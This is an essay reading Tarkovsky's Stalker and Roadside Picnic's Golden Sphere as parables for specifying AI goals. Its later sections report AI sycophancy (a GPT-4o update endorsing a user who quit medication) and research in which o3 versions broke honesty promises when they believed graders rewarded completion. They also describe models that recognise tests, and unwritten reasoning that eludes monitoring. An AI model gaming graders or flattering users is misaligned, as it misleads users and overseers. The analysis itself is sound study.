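Tarkovsky declined to say whether the Room works. In the Guerra interview he allows the viewer to doubt that it exists, or to take it for a myth, a joke or the Stalker's fantasy, and says that this remains a mystery. He says the Room is there "solely as pretext to revealing the personalities of the three protagonists", and adds that nobody can say for sure whether anyone has been happy there. In *Sculpting in Time* he calls the tale of Porcupine "either a true story, or else a legend". The film doesn't settle the question either, because the Stalker never sees his visitors again after he takes them back, so he has no idea how their wishes turned out. The only result he knows of is that Porcupine hanged himself.

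Tarkovsky says the two clients refuse to go in because they have looked into themselves and been horrified, and they "lack the spiritual courage to believe in themselves". Yet on the next page he maintains that each of the men comes away with faith. He seems to mean that they get it from the Stalker's wife, who meets them in the bar afterwards and whose devotion to her husband he calls the final miracle. He may have intended this, but in the bar the Writer talks about his dogs, and neither client says anything to confirm it.

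Roberts is kinder to the two clients. He explains that they stay out for fear that their true wishes might debase or horrify them, as Porcupine's did. This closely fits the Writer's first reason, and it makes staying out look prudent, perhaps even wise, for a man who suspects the worst of himself. It fits the Professor less well, because he says he is afraid of other people's desires but never mentions fearing his own, and he gives up both the bomb and the Room when he stops believing in the story.

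The Stalker takes the refusal as a loss of faith. At home he lies on the floor and complains that these educated men believe in nothing and that their organ of belief has withered. The Bulgarian scholar Andrei Raichev (2001) agrees, writing in a Russian essay that the film's main point is that modern people, the products of Europe, are afraid to believe and don't know how.

But the Stalker's own faith has a limit. His wife, trying to comfort him, offers to go to the Room with him and asks if he thinks she has nothing to wish for. She is the only person in the film who volunteers. He tells her she can't, and when she asks why, he says, "And if it doesn't work for you either?"

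## What does the story say about telling an AI what we want?

Few writers on AI have discussed the Golden Sphere. Those who mention *Roadside Picnic* usually focus on its aliens. *Imagining the Alien* (2026), which discusses how people picture extraterrestrial life, cites the novel for the technology the visitors leave behind, which humans study much as ants would deal with picnic crumbs. Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, applies the novel to AI. He reads the Visit as a picture of an intelligence with no interest in people, and later imagines the survivors of a nuclear war searching ruins for relics, like the novel's stalkers. He doesn't mention the Sphere or wishes.

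The usual story of a wish that goes wrong is King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) borrows the example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to warn about machines that follow instructions too literally.

### The essay of 2026

*The Golden Sphere* argues that developers grow an AI system rather than design it. They choose an architecture, a training objective and a dataset, then run the process and look at what comes out, but nobody writes the numbers inside the model that determine what it does. The essay then argues that a system made this way delivers whatever its makers measured, even if they wanted something else.

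Its best example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on user feedback, and the model began telling people what they wanted to hear. When one user reported giving up medication and picking up radio signals through the walls, the model approved. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained that the change had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. The essay does not treat this as a malfunction, since the model did what OpenAI's measurements rewarded.

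The essay is less reliable on the novel. It says the traps killed every stalker who ever tried to reach the Sphere, but Burbridge reached it and came home. The error matters because the essay compares the stalkers' faith in the Sphere with the public's faith in AI. Believing in AI takes less faith than believing in the Sphere, because AI companies have products that already do part of what they promise, while the stalkers have one survivor's word.

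The essay also draws on the film, in which Porcupine begged for his brother and got money. It concludes that the Sphere grants "only the wish you hold", which depends on how you have lived. The stalkers in the novel say something similar about innermost wishes, so the borrowing is fair up to a point. But nobody in the novel says that a man's conduct determines his innermost wish, and the essay relies on that claim for its verdict that the Sphere can't find a wish in Redrick that the Zone did not put there. His rescue of Arthur from the burning patch suggests that he had other wishes.

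A bigger problem with joining the two claims is that the Sphere and a trained system respond to different things. In the stalkers' legend, the Sphere ignores what a visitor says and grants what he wants most deeply, whereas a system trained on clicks pursues only clicks. GPT-4o flattered people because the new training signal measured only their approval in the moment. A machine that responded to their deepest wishes might have told some of them to take their medicine. A defender of the essay could reply that what a company optimises shows what it really wants, regardless of its mission statement. But OpenAI withdrew the update when it saw the results, which is some evidence that it had wanted something else, though bad publicity would also have given it a reason to withdraw it.

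### One wish, six machines

Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. If Redrick made his wish for free happiness for everybody to a machine powerful enough to carry it out, the result would depend on which of the six its makers had chosen.

If the machine follows the words, it needs something to count as happiness, and it will look for the easiest way to produce more of it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Gabriel gives a real example on a smaller scale, in which an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. For Redrick's wish, a drug in the water supply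 might be enough. Drugged people would meet the condition in Bouis's translation, that no one go away "unsatisfied". Drugging people without asking wrongs them, but a literal machine could still meet the Russian condition, because *obizhennyi* describes someone who has been wronged and feels it, and the machine could make sure nobody felt wronged.

Arthur would do better with a machine that followed his intentions, since he is shouting for joy and nobody could think he wants people drugged. But he has only goodwill and no plan, so even a machine that understood him perfectly would have to work out what makes people happy and what to do when making one person happy makes another unhappy. Gabriel makes this point about the instruction to "do what is best for everyone", which a machine can't understand as intended without also understanding people's values. Redrick gives the machine even less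 to work with. He repeats Arthur's words only because he can't think of any others, and as far as he intends anything, he wants the Sphere to decide.

A machine could instead ignore what Redrick says and infer his preferences from what he does. It would find a man who has spent years carrying things out of the Zone for money, who drinks, who provides for his family, and who led a boy to his death that morning. It might well bring him money. Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Redrick might have rescued Arthur at the burning patch out of kindness, or because he needed him alive for the grinder. His movements would have been the same either way, and he isn't sure himself which it was. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with hard lives learn to want less. Redrick says something close to this when he complains that the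 bastards never let him learn how to think. And if the machine adds up everybody's preferences, it will include the wish to see other people suffer, unless its makers tell it not to.

Informed preferences are those Redrick would have if he were rational and knew the facts. He would know whether anything can cure the Monkey, and he would not have to guess who "us" and "them" are. But Gabriel refers to David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming others. A better-informed Redrick might still want to punish people and just identify them more accurately.

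The wish comes closest to working if the machine serves people's interests, such as health, shelter, education, friendship and self-respect. Redrick's belief that one man's happiness is another's misery assumes that each man gets what he wants. Burbridge could have legs and Raspy a decent life without anyone else losing out. But Gabriel warns that a collective interest can seem to justify sacrificing an innocent person, and Redrick has reached the Sphere by sacrificing one. Gabriel also asks whose interests count, and whether only human ones do. A specialist has said that the Monkey is no longer human, so a machine that took "everybody" to mean every human being could leave out the child Redrick had hoped to cure.

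Gabriel favours values, meaning principles about what the machine ought to do, because they can combine people's instructions with limits on harming others. Such a machine could treat "let no one go away wronged" as a limit on its methods. But somebody has to choose the principles. Gabriel wants a fair way for people who disagree to settle on principles they can all endorse, rather than an attempt to discover the true morality and install it. Redrick has sworn to decide for everyone and has consulted nobody. Gray doubts that a machine could take over the choice of principles at all. He argues that conflicts of values have no technical solution, because what counts as a problem is already a value judgement. His example is whether rising divorce rates are a symptom of family breakdown or a mark of women's empowerment.

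Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes avoiding the conflict by giving each person a separate simulated universe, which an AI continually adjusts to that person's values. Redrick could then be happy without making Burbridge unhappy. Yampolskiy makes an exception for people who want others to get less of what they want, and Redrick was one of these a few minutes before his plea. Another problem is that the Monkey he met in his own universe might be only a convincing imitation, and he wants his actual daughter to get better.

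Porcupine's money is harder to place on Gabriel's list. If the Writer's account is right, Porcupine expressed the intention of getting his brother back. The 2026 essay in effect treats the money as a revealed preference, since Porcupine had spent years hauling contraband for it. The money was hardly in his interest, or what he would have preferred if he had known that he would hang himself within a week. The Writer describes a wish that a man doesn't state and would disown if he saw it, which is not on the list. Yudkowsky discusses such wishes: "We may want things we don't want to want." He imagines a man, Fred, who has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but believes that murder is wrong, and he says that murdering Steve would not count as helping Fred. By that standard the Room did not help Porcupine either, even if it identified his wish correctly.

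### Leaving the choice to the machine

Redrick puts almost nothing into words. The now-defunct Open-Source Wish Project went to the other extreme and tried to write common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong. Yampolskiy quotes its wish for immortality, a single enormous sentence. It sets how fast the wisher's body heals and limits illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in any year. The wisher can become younger by saying one phrase five times, or die by saying another five times. The wish also adopts the ISO definitions of the day and the year as of 2006. Yampolskiy still calls it "far from foolproof". For one thing, it doesn't mention other people, so the wisher could end up in perfect health on an empty planet.

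Yudkowsky later used a thought experiment to explain why adding clauses to a wish doesn't make it safe. Your mother is in a burning building, and you have a device that brings about any outcome you can describe to it. You ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You care about her life, her health, her peace of mind and, somewhat less, the family dog. You can't foresee which of these the device will sacrifice. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to contain a person's entire morality. A genie that already judged outcomes as you do would be safe, and you could tell it to do what you ought to wish for.

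Redrick's request to the Sphere resembles a proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper considers what a machine should do when a person asks for the wrong thing. In its example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes agree.

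Yudkowsky also called a volition muddled when it contradicts itself. Redrick's fits this description, because he asks for happiness for everyone shortly after wanting hell for some of them. When people's volitions are too chaotic to work out, Yudkowsky would have the machine leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. A machine built on these lines might do nothing for Redrick until he had thought some more, and he has just found that he can't do that.

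Redrick appeals to a Sphere that is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-understanding, but he doesn't say whether it is kind. Such a Sphere could know exactly what he wants and do something else, because understanding a wish is different from having the goal of granting it.

Telling a superintelligent machine to do what its makers mean helps only if it already aims at what people mean, and giving it that aim is the problem its makers started with. People sometimes object that the instruction would be enough, because such a machine would be bound to know what its makers meant. It probably would, but it could know this without aiming at it. Yudkowsky has since said that his burning-building example was never about whether an AI could understand human values. Redrick likewise can't make the Sphere care about choosing well by leaving the choice of wish to it.

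Current models can already understand what their developers want and do otherwise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that required breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. The late version often spelled out the choice in its written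 reasoning. Companies would normally add safety training before release, so these figures don't show how often a released model would do the same.

Leaving the choice to a machine can still be worthwhile. If developers could build one with the goal of finding out what people want, they would not have to write down the whole of morality in advance. They would have less to specify, but they would have to get that goal right before they let the machine decide anything.

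### Where the comparison is weak

No wish in the novel is shown turning out badly. Burbridge is pleased with his children, and the book ends before Redrick gets an answer. Porcupine, whose wish does go wrong, comes from the film, and the Writer's explanation of what happened to him may be wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the danger of goal misspecification, in which an AI pursues a poorly specified goal in a way nobody intended. The paper compares this to people finding loopholes in a law, satisfying its letter but not its spirit. The story of Midas illustrates this danger much better than Redrick's does.

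Unlike Midas, who knew what he wanted but didn't foresee how it would harm him, Redrick has no wish until the last few lines, and careful drafting could not have given him one. Developers who want a goal for a machine that will affect everybody have to deal with Redrick's problem first, because they can't check a goal for loopholes until they have one.

The Sphere also differs from an AI in that nobody in the novel trained it. The stalkers find it ready-made, whereas the 2026 essay says that "We are building the Sphere". Redrick can change only what he says to it, while developers choose an AI's data and objective and can alter both when the results are bad. Højmark and colleagues could compare early and late versions of the same model and watch it come to favour the grader, which nobody can do with the Sphere because its history is unknown.

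For the same reason, the story doesn't help with what Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. Here the developers may have specified the goal perfectly, but the AI learns a different one that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing. The difference appears only after release.

A defender of the comparison can answer that people may make something without understanding it. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, long aimed to explain fully how they work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within eighteen months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Developers still know far more about their models than Pillman knows about the Sphere, which he has never handled, but they can't explain them the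 way an engineer could explain an engine.

The largest difference is that people can question an AI and correct it, while Redrick gets one request. Even Burbridge, who seems to have gone back several times, needed another person's life for each visit. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fail, partly because AI changes the world in which people apply it. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain itself clearly. If it learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, the old definition no longer covers what they care about. Spizzirri doesn't object to stating values as long as people keep revising the statement. Redrick makes his wish on behalf of everyone and can't revise it, so he would be caught in this trap even if he worded it well.

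However, correction depends on noticing that something is wrong, which may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who reads only what such a model writes may miss much of what led to its answer. Anthropic is therefore also working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity.

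A model asked about its aims may also recognise the question as a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to side with users over graders because it expected graders to reward that choice. They warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what its graders reward in a particular setting. The model would then pass the next test in that setting whether or not its aims had changed.
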